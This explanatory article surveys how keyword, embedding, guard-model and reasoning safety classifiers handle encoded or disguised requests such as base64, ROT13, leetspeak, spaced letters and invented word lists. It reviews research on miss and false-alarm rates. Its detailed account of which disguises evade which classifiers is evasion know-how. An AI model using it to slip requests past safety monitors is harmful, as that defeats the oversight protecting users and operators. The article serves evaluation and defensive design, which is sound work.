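# Encoded and disguised requests: how keyword, embedding and reasoning safety classifiers handle them

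## Safety classifiers and disguised text

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether to allow a message to an AI service or the service's reply. It runs alongside the large language model that writes the replies. Companies add classifiers because training a language model to refuse harmful requests works only part of the time. Jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, exploit the failures.

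A user can disguise a request such as "bake a cake" by writing it as a string of letters and digits, in a simple cipher, with numerals in place of vowels, or in a language they made up two messages earlier. The generator, the model that answers the user, may interpret such text correctly. Whether the classifier does too depends on how it works and how much of the conversation it receives.

### Where the classifier sits

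A classifier can check the prompt before the generator answers, check the reply afterwards, or do both. Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out language models through Amazon's cloud business AWS, can check at both points. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the prompt against every policy the customer has switched on, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the prompt fails a check, Bedrock sends the user a fixed message written by the customer and discards the generator's output. If the prompt passes, Bedrock then evaluates the reply. If the reply fails, Bedrock either replaces it with a fixed message or removes only the sensitive parts.

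Replies are hard to check in time because chat services display them while the model is still writing. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while a random-looking string is split into many. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an output classifier they built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It gives a new harm score at every token, and the system cuts off the reply once the score passes a limit.

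A classifier that receives only the reply can misjudge it, since some coded replies make no sense without the prompt that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated.

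### The classifier's verdict and the generator's refusal

The generator can also refuse a request itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer receives a status value, the stop reason "refusal", when a classifier intervenes, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. The classifier can act before the generator produces any tokens or partway through a reply, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The developer can usually still get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model, because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capabilities.

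The share of attacks blocked by a model and by its classifiers varies, but in one test the classifiers did most of the blocking. Sharma and colleagues tried jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the training data. The Claude model alone refused 14% of them, while the system with classifiers refused over 95%. A disguise that defeated the classifiers would have left little protection, at least against attacks of that kind.

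The two verdicts also tend to come from models of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 with an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model. Using a smaller model makes sense because the classifier runs on every exchange and has to use little compute. But a smaller model may also be worse at decoding disguised text. The decoding gap is the set of disguised requests that the generator can decode but its classifier cannot.

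### Four designs

A keyword filter compares text with a list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the filter in Amazon Bedrock, which checks prompts and replies for exact matches. Customers can switch on a ready-made list of profanities and add up to 10,000 entries, each up to three words long. The BLOCK setting replaces matching text with a fixed message, and the NONE setting lets the text through and only reports the match. Because the filter matches words rather than meaning, a list that contained "cake" would stop both "bake a cake" and "the exam was a piece of cake" but pass "put a sponge in the oven".

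An embedding classifier judges a text by its embedding, a list of numbers that a model has learned to assign so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to run locally in under 100 milliseconds, which receives a prompt and returns "block" or "allow". A preprocessing step first searches for base64 and decodes any that it finds. A small neural network then turns each token into 384 numbers, averages them over the whole prompt and scales the result to length one, which gives a vector x. In logistic regression, the simplest of the seven classifiers tested, training supplies a weight for each number (together, w) and a constant b. The classifier computes z = w·x + b and converts it into a harm probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The prompt passes if p is below a threshold, by default 0.25. With z = −2,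 for instance, p is about 0.12, so the prompt passes at the default threshold. The classifier receives only x, not the words of the prompt, so it cannot use any information that the embedding leaves out.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark text as safe or unsafe. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, presents a small one, LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It takes a prompt and any reply, and in a single pass labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies, and whether the reply is harmful. Others are far larger, such as the guard that NVIDIA (2025) built on Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Guard models differ only slightly from embedding classifiers, in how much of the network is trained. Reflex-Guard puts a small trained classifier on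 top of a ready-made embedding model, whereas Na adjusted every weight in the network. Most guards learn a fixed list of categories, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out, but a category such as violence or self-harm covers legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. HaloGuard's developers instead wrote rules for both the harmful and the legitimate side of each boundary, and generated their training examples from those rules.

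A judge is a general language model that receives a text along with a policy or question and returns a verdict. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first, while other judges return the verdict alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning judge available in versions of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It is not purely a general model, because OpenAI fine-tuned it for classification, but the policy stays outside its weights. Developers supply the policy with each request, so they can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the company's older classifiers, which never receive the written policy and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers to put the policy in the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the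 start of a conversation, and the content in the user message. The answer can be a 0 or 1, a category label, or a verdict with a short rationale and the numbers of the rules behind it. Developers can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that its internal reasoning judge should review. Cunningham and colleagues arranged one of their systems in a similar way, with a lightweight first stage that checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a second stage that used more computing power. If the first classifier in such a system scores an encoded message as harmless, the message never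 reaches the next stage, even if that stage could have decoded it.

### Misses and false alarms

Classifiers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a classifier passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and flags 90 of the harmful ones and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. It has passed 10 of the 100 harmful requests, so its miss rate is 10%. Its false alarm rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%.

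Published error rates are easy to misread because they can have different denominators. NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* is the model card for an embedding classifier that takes in 768 numbers and returns a yes-or-no label with a confidence score. It gives a miss rate of 4.35%, a false alarm rate of 0.42%, and an overall error rate below 1%. The miss rate can be higher than the overall error rate because it is a share of jailbreaks alone, while the overall rate is a share of all test examples.

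Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a test set. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would contain 100 harmful ones. The classifier in the worked example would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore aim for false alarm rates far below 1%. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Some of those flagged requests may have been harmful, so the flag rate only approximates the false alarm rate, but the two are close if nearly all users are harmless.

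Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator can move the threshold to reduce either missed harmful requests or false alarms, but doing so increases the other. Ahmed and colleagues had to lower their threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to best detect a family of attacks that hides the parts of a request inside harmless templates, and a threshold that low also blocks more harmless prompts. A fair comparison of classifiers therefore holds one error rate fixed and compares the other. Na found that, at a 1% false alarm rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and a guard that writes out its reasoning caught 10.1%, although such guards had nearly the same averages as LeanGuard on the usual benchmarks.

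A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge on 91 conversations. It recognised 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included a list of known techniques. All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%.

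The same problem is worse with encoded text. A classifier that flags every base64 string catches every harmful request in base64, but it also blocks every harmless one, such as an encoded cake recipe. Its discrimination, the detection rate on encoded harmful requests minus the false alarm rate on encoded harmless ones, is therefore zero.

### "Bake a cake" in five disguises

In disguised text, someone has changed the characters or words by a rule that lets a reader recover the meaning. The five versions below differ mainly in what the reader needs to undo the change.

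| Disguise | "bake a cake" becomes | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | YmFrZSBhIGNha2U= | A public conversion table |
| ROT13 cipher | onxr n pnxr | The key, a shift of 13 letters |
| Leetspeak | b4k3 4 c4k3 | Familiarity with English spelling |
| Letter spacing | b a k e a c a k e | Familiarity with English spelling |
| Invented language | zelp u morrit | The word list from the conversation |

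Base64 is a public encoding that computers use to send files through channels designed for text. It takes three characters at a time, 24 bits in all, splits them into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with a character from a fixed list of 64. "Bake a cake" has eleven characters, counting the spaces, and becomes sixteen, the last of them an equals sign that fills a gap. Anyone who recognises the format can reverse it exactly, but the original words are not visible in the encoded text. Even a list of encoded words would be of limited use, because the result depends on where a word falls in the sentence. The word "cake" by itself becomes Y2FrZQ==, which looks nothing like the second half of the string in the table.

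A cipher has a rule and a key. ROT13 and related ciphers move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is that number. Because ROT13's name gives the key, it works in practice much like a public encoding. It also leaves spaces in place and preserves shared endings, so "bake" and "cake" become "onxr" and "pnxr". A cipher that replaces each letter according to a randomly scrambled alphabet has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, so the reader has to find the key in the conversation or work it out from patterns in the text.

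Leetspeak and letter spacing change a word's spelling but leave it readable to a person. Software has trouble with them because "c4k3" does not match "cake" on a word list and because the altered words break into different tokens. Giarrusso and colleagues classify character swaps as "surface obfuscation" and spacing as "token splitting". They put base64 in a third class with emojis, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and languages that are scarce in training data. In a classroom exercise, 48 students attacked a seven-billion-parameter Italian model. Attempts that involved encoding or obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate among the study's seven families of technique. Plain requests succeeded in 6.4%. These results are for a generator without a separate classifier, and a model of that size may have failed to follow some of the codes.

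"Zelp u morrit" means "bake a cake" only because an earlier message defined "zelp" as "bake", "u" as "a" and "morrit" as "cake". It has no familiar format or standard key, so even a highly capable classifier cannot recover the meaning from the latest message alone. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about replies: one in base64 is intelligible without the prompt, but one that uses agreed substitutes for words may not be. Length limits can have the same effect as a missing message. LeanGuard processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so it cannot use a word list outside that window. Sharma and colleagues avoided the need for decoding by training their input classifier to block attempts to establish coded communication.

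A classifier that blocks an encoded request may have recovered its meaning, or it may only have reacted to a string that does not resemble ordinary English. The block alone does not show which. A keyword filter cannot decode text. Embedding classifiers and guard models could have learned some common encodings from their training data, and a reasoning judge could write out the decoded sentence before ruling on it. Results on ordinary benchmarks give little reason to expect much from that extra step. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning and got average F1 scores, which fall with both misses and false alarms, of 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100. However, Na expects reasoning to help when a verdict takes several dependent steps, and decoding a message before judging it seems to be such a task.

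## What disguised text does to keyword and embedding classifiers

Computers store each character as a number, such as 97 for a lowercase "a" and 52 for "4". An exact-match keyword filter searches a message for the sequence of numbers that spells a listed word. If "cake" is on the list, changing one character to make "c4ke" is enough to prevent a match.

### Why a longer list does not help much

The number of altered spellings that a keyword list would need to include multiplies with every letter in a word. If a writer has two ways to write each letter, a word of n letters has 2^n forms, so "cake" has 16 and "baking" has 64. With three ways per letter, "baking" has 729. A six-letter word also has five gaps between its letters, and if the writer can put a space in any of them, the 64 forms become 64 × 32 = 2,048. Amazon Bedrock's limit of 10,000 custom entries would cover 156 six-letter words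 at 64 forms each, but only four at 2,048.

Two ways to write each letter is a low estimate. For a test of toxicity classifiers in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) compiled a dictionary of readable substitutes that gives several options for a single letter and allows vowels to be dropped.

One pattern can replace many entries in a keyword list. In a regular expression, a notation for describing sets of strings, c[a4]k[e3] matches "cake", "c4ke", "cak3" and "c4k3", but it covers only the substitutions its writer thought of. Approximate matching is more flexible because it accepts any string within a set number of changes from a listed word. But "c4k3" is two changes from "cake", while "bake", "lake" and "care" are only one, so a filter loose enough to catch "c4k3" would also flag the other three. Longer words cause fewer of these false matches because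 they have fewer ordinary words spelled almost the same way.

ROT13 is easier for a word list to catch than leetspeak because each word has exactly one ROT13 form. The alphabet has only 25 possible shifts, so 25 extra entries per word cover every cipher of this type. A randomly scrambled alphabet can turn "cake" into any of 358,800 strings (26 × 25 × 24 × 23), including ordinary words such as "bird", so a list that contained them all would block normal English.

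### From characters to a decision boundary

An embedding classifier can recognize similar text without a keyword match. "Bake a cake" and "put a sponge in the oven" can get similar vectors even though the only word they share is "a". But this depends on the tokens, which disguised text breaks up.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, describe byte-pair encoding, a common way of making tokens. It starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a body of training text, so frequent strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. In one of their examples, the GPT-4o tokenizer turned a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens. After a cipher shifted every letter by three places, the passage was the same length but took 294 tokens.

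A tokenizer might keep "bake", "a" and "cake" whole but cut "b4k3 4 c4k3" into single letters and digits. The embedding model assigns each token numbers that depend on how it appeared in the training text. "Cake" will have appeared near "oven" and "flour" many times, but "k" on its own will have appeared near almost anything, so its numbers carry little information about the subject. The network's layers then adjust each token's numbers based on the tokens around it, which can partly reconstruct a broken word if similar fragments occurred in training. Finally, the model averages the numbers across all the tokens.

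As a simplified example of how averaging affects the score, suppose an operator wants to block requests about baking. Each "bake" or "cake" token counts as 6 and every other token counts as 0. The score z is the average of these numbers, minus 2.

- "Bake a cake" has three tokens with an average of 4. That gives z = 2 and a probability of 0.88, so the classifier blocks it.
- "Bake a c4k3" has six tokens if "c4k3" breaks into four. The average is 1, z is −1 and the probability is 0.27, barely above a threshold of 0.25.
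- In base64 no token relates to baking. The average is 0, z is −2 and the probability is 0.12, so the request passes.

Breaking up a word removes its contribution, and the extra fragments dilute the other words' contributions. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and depend on context, but the dilution is similar.

By the same arithmetic, leetspeak in every word would also score 0. In practice, it often leaves part of the signal because many writers alter only a few words. Most consonants also stay in place, so recognisable pieces of a word may survive as tokens. Leetspeak is also common enough online that an embedding model's training data probably includes some of it.

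Base64 leaves almost nothing of the original text for an embedding model to use, since no letter has a fixed counterpart in the output and the spaces between words disappear. Some embedding models also convert all text to lower case first, which destroys a base64 message because capital and small letters stand for different groups of bits. The resulting vector may reflect that the text is an odd string, but it reflects little of what the text is about. It therefore falls on one side of the decision boundary (the set of vectors that score exactly at the threshold) for reasons unrelated to baking. ROT13 keeps the spaces, but "onxr", the encoded form of "bake", has no more connection with ovens than a base64 fragment does.

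### Reflex-Guard with and without its decoder

Reflex-Guard, which decodes base64 before embedding, directly measures this loss. Ahmed and colleagues say they decode prompts because encoded ones "appear similar to benign content in the embedding space".

With the decoder, the most accurate of the seven classifiers tested flagged all 100 harmful prompts in base64 at the default threshold of 0.25, and the average harm probability was 0.63. Without the decoder, the same embedding model and classifier flagged only 7 of them, and the average fell to 0.09.

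The comparison is good evidence that the embedding stage loses the message, but weaker evidence that encoded prompts resemble harmless ones. Ahmed and colleagues did not report results for harmless prompts in base64, so it is unknown how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless encoded prompts. Their figures for ordinary harmless prompts also conflict. They report a highest score of 0.027 among 2,000 of these prompts, which would put the average of 0.09 for undecoded base64 well above normal text. But they also report that 95.2% of flagged prompts were harmful, so the other 4.8% must have been harmless prompts that scored at least 0.25.

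*CURaTE* (2026) uses an embedding filter to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten chosen material. Base64 also substantially reduced this filter's detection rate, as its developers had expected. They too suggest adding a step that identifies encoded input before the embedding.

Ahmed and colleagues' formula counts any four letters or digits in a row as base64, including the word "cake". A working decoder therefore needs a further check, such as whether the decoded result is readable. A decoder also handles only the encodings it was built for. Ahmed and colleagues name ROT13 among the encodings that hide harmful intent from filters, but the preprocessing they describe decodes only base64.

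### Spelling changes in tests

Researchers have studied altered spelling for longer than they have studied base64, mostly in hate speech. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) tested four classifiers on *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short sentences grouped into 29 tests. Five of these tests alter the spelling of hateful sentences. Two of the classifiers were versions of BERT, an early language model, that the researchers had fine-tuned on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences each classifier caught.

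| Change | Harmless illustration | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | baek a cake | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Missing letters | bke a cake | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Missing spaces | bakea cake | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Added spaces | b a k e a cake | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Leetspeak | b4ke a cake | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
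| All hateful sentences | | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Added spaces and leetspeak did the most harm to the BERT models, which missed more than half of each. Perspective did better but still missed almost a third of the leetspeak. The bottom row includes the altered sentences, so the gap between normal and altered spelling is wider than it looks. The lowest detection rate on leetspeak, SiftNinja's 16.2%, was still above Reflex-Guard's 7% on undecoded base64. This is consistent with leetspeak preserving some of the signal, though the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison.

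SiftNinja caught a larger share of hateful sentences with added spaces than of hateful sentences in general. It may have flagged the spacing itself, or particular words in that test. HateCheck contains no harmless sentences with altered spelling, so we can't tell which from its results.

Later models did better on the full suite, but they were general language models following an instruction, so they count as judges rather than surface classifiers. Some of them may also have trained on HateCheck's sentences, which had been public for years. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three fairly small models on HateCheck and could rule out such training for only one, Google's Flan-T5-XL.

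In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese developers (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966 over the whole suite. Calculated from Röttger and colleagues' results, the same measure is 0.69 for Perspective and 0.56 and 0.57 for the BERT models. Spelling no longer seems to be the main difficulty. When one of the four, Hy4 Preview, missed a hateful sentence, it tended to miss the respelled version too (the correlation was 0.55). Many of its errors were on hateful statements about women. It had trouble with the content of these statements however they were spelled, and often treated them as personal dislike.

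### Leetspeak on a live platform

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked chat text with hash signs. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded the chat on public servers of four games in 2024 and 2025 and transcribed about two million messages from 105,214 users. They recorded the chat after filtering, so any message they could read had passed. They also reviewed 12,612 messages to study 94 users whose earlier messages the filter had masked. Some of these users switched to leetspeak or other altered spellings, and the new versions passed the filter.

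The study does not yield a miss rate, because Kaushik and Hasan picked users with at least seven masked messages and stopped reviewing once no new techniques appeared. This method works for cataloguing techniques but not for estimating how common they are. Their transcription software also often misread a row of hash signs as the digit 4 or the letter H. They filtered for such errors when they searched for masked text, but a few apparent cases of leetspeak could still be masked words.

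The filter that these users got past combined rules with small specialised models, according to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026). The company describes these models as good at finding listed words but poor at reasoning and therefore at recognising new terms. In March 2026 Roblox announced that the system now also sends a message to a very large model when the small models are uncertain about it. Roblox reports that this has improved detection of leetspeak but gives no figure. The recordings predate the announcement, so the study does not cover the new arrangement. The large model can help only when the small ones are uncertain, which is more likely with "c4k3" than with a disguise that leaves no trace of the original word.

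### The case for surface classifiers

Operators have good reasons to keep surface classifiers despite these failures, including speed. On a modest graphics processor, Reflex-Guard needed about 35 milliseconds for the embedding and as little as 2 more for the classifier. The full pipeline averaged 53 milliseconds with logistic regression, although the slowest 1% of requests took over 300. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, but they took that figure from earlier work instead of running both systems on the same hardware.

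Word lists are faster still. The same word always produces the same result, and an operator can trace any block to a particular entry. Changes also take effect quickly. Roblox uses its rules to block new kinds of content within minutes of a news event. Kaushik and Hasan recommend regular expressions and approximate matching for altered spellings. They think these may work better than language models and would cost less, so operators could reserve the models for harder cases such as grooming.

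Training on altered text can also recover much of the lost accuracy. Lees and colleagues built a classifier for Perspective that has no fixed vocabulary. It takes in raw bytes and learns during training how to group them into blocks of one to four, so it doesn't have to represent an unusual spelling with tokens made for other words. They tested it and other classifiers on English comments in which they had replaced between 0% and 50% of the letters with look-alikes. Every classifier did worse as the share rose, but theirs did best at every level above zero.

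Lees and colleagues then fine-tuned their model on comments with 30% of the letters altered. It recovered fully, to an AUC of 86.0, meaning a randomly chosen toxic comment had an 86% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. A model with a fixed vocabulary, mT5-small, reached 84.5 after the same training, 2.1 points below its score on normal text. These results are better evidence than a detection rate alone because toxic and harmless comments were both altered, so a classifier that merely reacted to odd characters would have gained nothing. The smaller version of their model was also fast, taking a median of 45 milliseconds per request in a load test.

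The substitutions all came from one dictionary, though, which Lees and colleagues did not intend to represent everything that real users do. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of similar tests for Southeast Asian languages, gives some reason for caution, because the benefit of fine-tuning the classifiers depended on how well the training matched the phenomena in the tests.

### What training can cover

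Training on altered text works well against disguises that follow a known rule and leave some of the original in place, such as leetspeak, added spaces, and swapped or missing letters. Developers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary labelled text. Alternatively, they can undo the changes before classification. Training can also cover every shift cipher with 25 versions of each example.

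Decoding Base64 with a decoder is more sensible than training a small network to read it. Training is possible in principle because Base64 follows a single public rule, but a word's encoded form changes with its position. The network would therefore have to learn an exact conversion that Reflex-Guard's preprocessing performs in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

When text is written in a scrambled alphabet, examples that use one key give almost no information about what the letters mean under another, and there are far too many keys to train on each. A capable model could work out the key from the patterns in a long message, but a classifier that averages token vectors has no step for doing this.

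No amount of training can make a classifier reliable on invented languages if it doesn't see how the words were defined. Suppose one user defines "morrit" as "cake" and another defines it as "bomb". "Zelp u morrit" is then harmless in the first conversation and harmful in the second. A classifier that receives only those three words gives them the same score both times, so it must misclassify one of the messages.

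## Flagging a strange format and reading the message

Training on disguised text may teach a classifier to recover the meaning, or only to treat any text that looks disguised as unsafe. A test set that contains only harmful requests gives the same result in both cases.

Suppose an operator wants to block requests about baking, and a classifier blocks "onxr n pnxr", which is "bake a cake" in ROT13. To find out why, a tester can send an encoded harmless control, such as "jnfu n pbng", which is "wash a coat" in the same cipher. A classifier that has decoded both strings blocks only the first, while one that reacts to the format blocks both. The control works best when it differs from the harmful request only in meaning, and these two strings have the same length and spacing.

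With many such requests, a tester can calculate the classifier's discrimination for one encoding, which is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that flags nothing or guesses at random scores about 0, and one that flags harmless requests more often than harmful ones scores below 0. Discrimination is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 0.95 gives a discrimination of 0.90.

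The discrimination figure depends on the threshold. If a classifier scores every encoded harmful request 0.9 and every encoded harmless one 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 flags them all. Discrimination at that threshold is zero, even though the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The figure also needs a plain-text baseline, since a classifier that is mediocre on ordinary English will probably be mediocre on encoded English too.

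### What harmful-only tests hide

Researchers often don't test how models handle harmless requests written in the attack's format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) read two benchmarks of excessive refusal and eleven papers on attacks that transform the input. Only one of the thirteen reported how often models wrongly flagged such harmless requests. In that paper, the rate reached 40% for one model and cipher.

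Their own experiment tested generators rather than safety classifiers, but it shows how misleading a test without harmless requests can be. They replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same and put a line naming the encoding before each request. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 of 100 harmful requests in this form and 99 of 100 harmless ones. In plain text, it had refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 of the disguised harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama above Qwen, although Llama's discrimination (its refusal rate on harmful requests minus its rate on harmless ones) was zero and Qwen's was 0.61.

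Llama reacted mostly to the announcement. When the same announcement preceded harmless requests in ordinary letters, Llama refused 83 of 100, while Qwen refused 12. A careful test therefore also needs a plain-text control with the same announcement, to separate its effect from that of the characters.

### Fifteen models tested on both kinds of request

The broadest comparison of guard models that includes harmless controls is *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers 13 guard models and two judges, which are the same general model, Mistral 7B, given two different instructions. Most of the 15 have between one and nine billion parameters.

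Each model received 100 harmful prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, an existing test suite, and 100 harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez then altered both sets. For the spelling changes, they used software to pick out the keywords in each prompt and altered only those. They also used three ciphers: ROT13, Morse code, and one that replaces each letter with its Unicode number, which computers use to store it.

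They reported miss rates and false alarm rates. The table gives the discrimination calculated from them.

| Model | Plain text | Spaced letters | Leetspeak | ROT13 | Morse | Unicode numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.01 |
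| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
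| MD-Judge | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, MD-Judge's prompt | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most models handled spaced letters fairly well. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded of the guards, caught 97% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. On leetspeak it caught 90% but flagged 21% of harmless prompts. These results are for sentences with a few altered words, and a prompt written entirely in leetspeak would give the model far fewer unaltered words to classify.

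IBM's Granite Guardian models show why the control matters. On ROT13, the 3 8B version flagged 96% of the harmful prompts and 95% of the harmless ones, so its verdict carried almost no information about the content, even though its 4% miss rate was the lowest of the fifteen. On leetspeak, it flagged every harmful prompt and 92% of the harmless ones.

The same model classified prompts with spaced letters almost perfectly, flagged every prompt written in Unicode numbers and passed every prompt in Morse. A guard can respond to the message in one encoding, to the format in another and to neither in a third, so a single result doesn't justify calling the model a format detector. Bassani and Sanchez think the Granite models learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe. Granite's developers say the training data included adversarial attacks, which might explain this. But MD-Judge was also trained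 on attacks, and it passed every ciphered prompt.

One remedy is to add altered harmless text to the training data as well. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard model for Russian this way, applying eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and harmless examples. On altered Russian requests, the model caught 87% of the harmful ones and flagged 13% of the harmless ones, a discrimination of 0.74. Qwen3Guard 8B, a much larger guard, scored 0.80 (85% and 5%), and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.60 (84% and 24%). The alterations were mild, and included changing everything to lower case, so the results are weak evidence about ciphers. But the HiveTrace model had more false alarms than most of the 14 others tested, which suggests that balanced training data alone does not stop a guard from reacting to odd text.

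### Whether guard models understand any ciphers

Bassani and Sanchez conclude that guard models are "not able to understand the meaning of ciphered user requests", and most of their data fits this. They tested fifteen models on three ciphers, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model gave all 200 prompts the same verdict. The model passed all the prompts in 22 of these combinations and flagged them all in seven.

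The clearest exceptions are in the ROT13 column. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 of the 100 harmful prompts and 3 of the 100 harmless ones, a discrimination of 0.23. With samples this small, some difference could arise by chance. The standard error of a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, each from 100 prompts, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100)

With shares of 0.26 and 0.03, the standard error of the difference is 0.047, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.32. Among 45 comparisons, a couple would probably fall outside their 95% range by chance, but this difference is almost five standard errors from zero. Granite Guardian 3 2B's difference of 0.28, from 57 harmful and 29 harmless prompts flagged, is about four standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

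However, the two sets of prompts may differ in something other than meaning. Llama Guard 3 1B scored −0.24 on Morse because it flagged 70 harmful prompts and 94 harmless ones. That result is also more than four standard errors from zero, and understanding Morse can't explain it, since a model that understood the prompts would have flagged the harmful ones more often. The two sets must have differed in some way that survives encoding, such as length or repeated words. Such a difference could also have produced part of another model's 0.23. Bassani and Sanchez do not report matching their prompts for length or topic.

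Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, measured how much prompt length can matter. They used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Even with topics matched, the harmful prompts were longer, averaging 86 characters against 74. For each main result, they calculated the discrimination that a rule based only on length could have achieved if it blocked as many prompts as the guard. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.34.

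They also ran Llama Guard 3 8B on ROT13, with a line in front that named the cipher. The guard had blocked 98 of the harmful prompts in plain text, but it blocked only two in ROT13. Its discrimination in ROT13 was at most 0.02, so the 0.23 did not carry over to a second set of prompts, at least with this introduction. SimpleSafetyTests consists of blatantly unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard may have recognised the ROT13 forms of a few alarming words, which requires much less than following a sentence. Those forms occur online because forums have long used the cipher to hide spoilers. Bassani and Sanchez's statement is too absolute for ROT13, but it accurately describes what these guards can be relied on to do.

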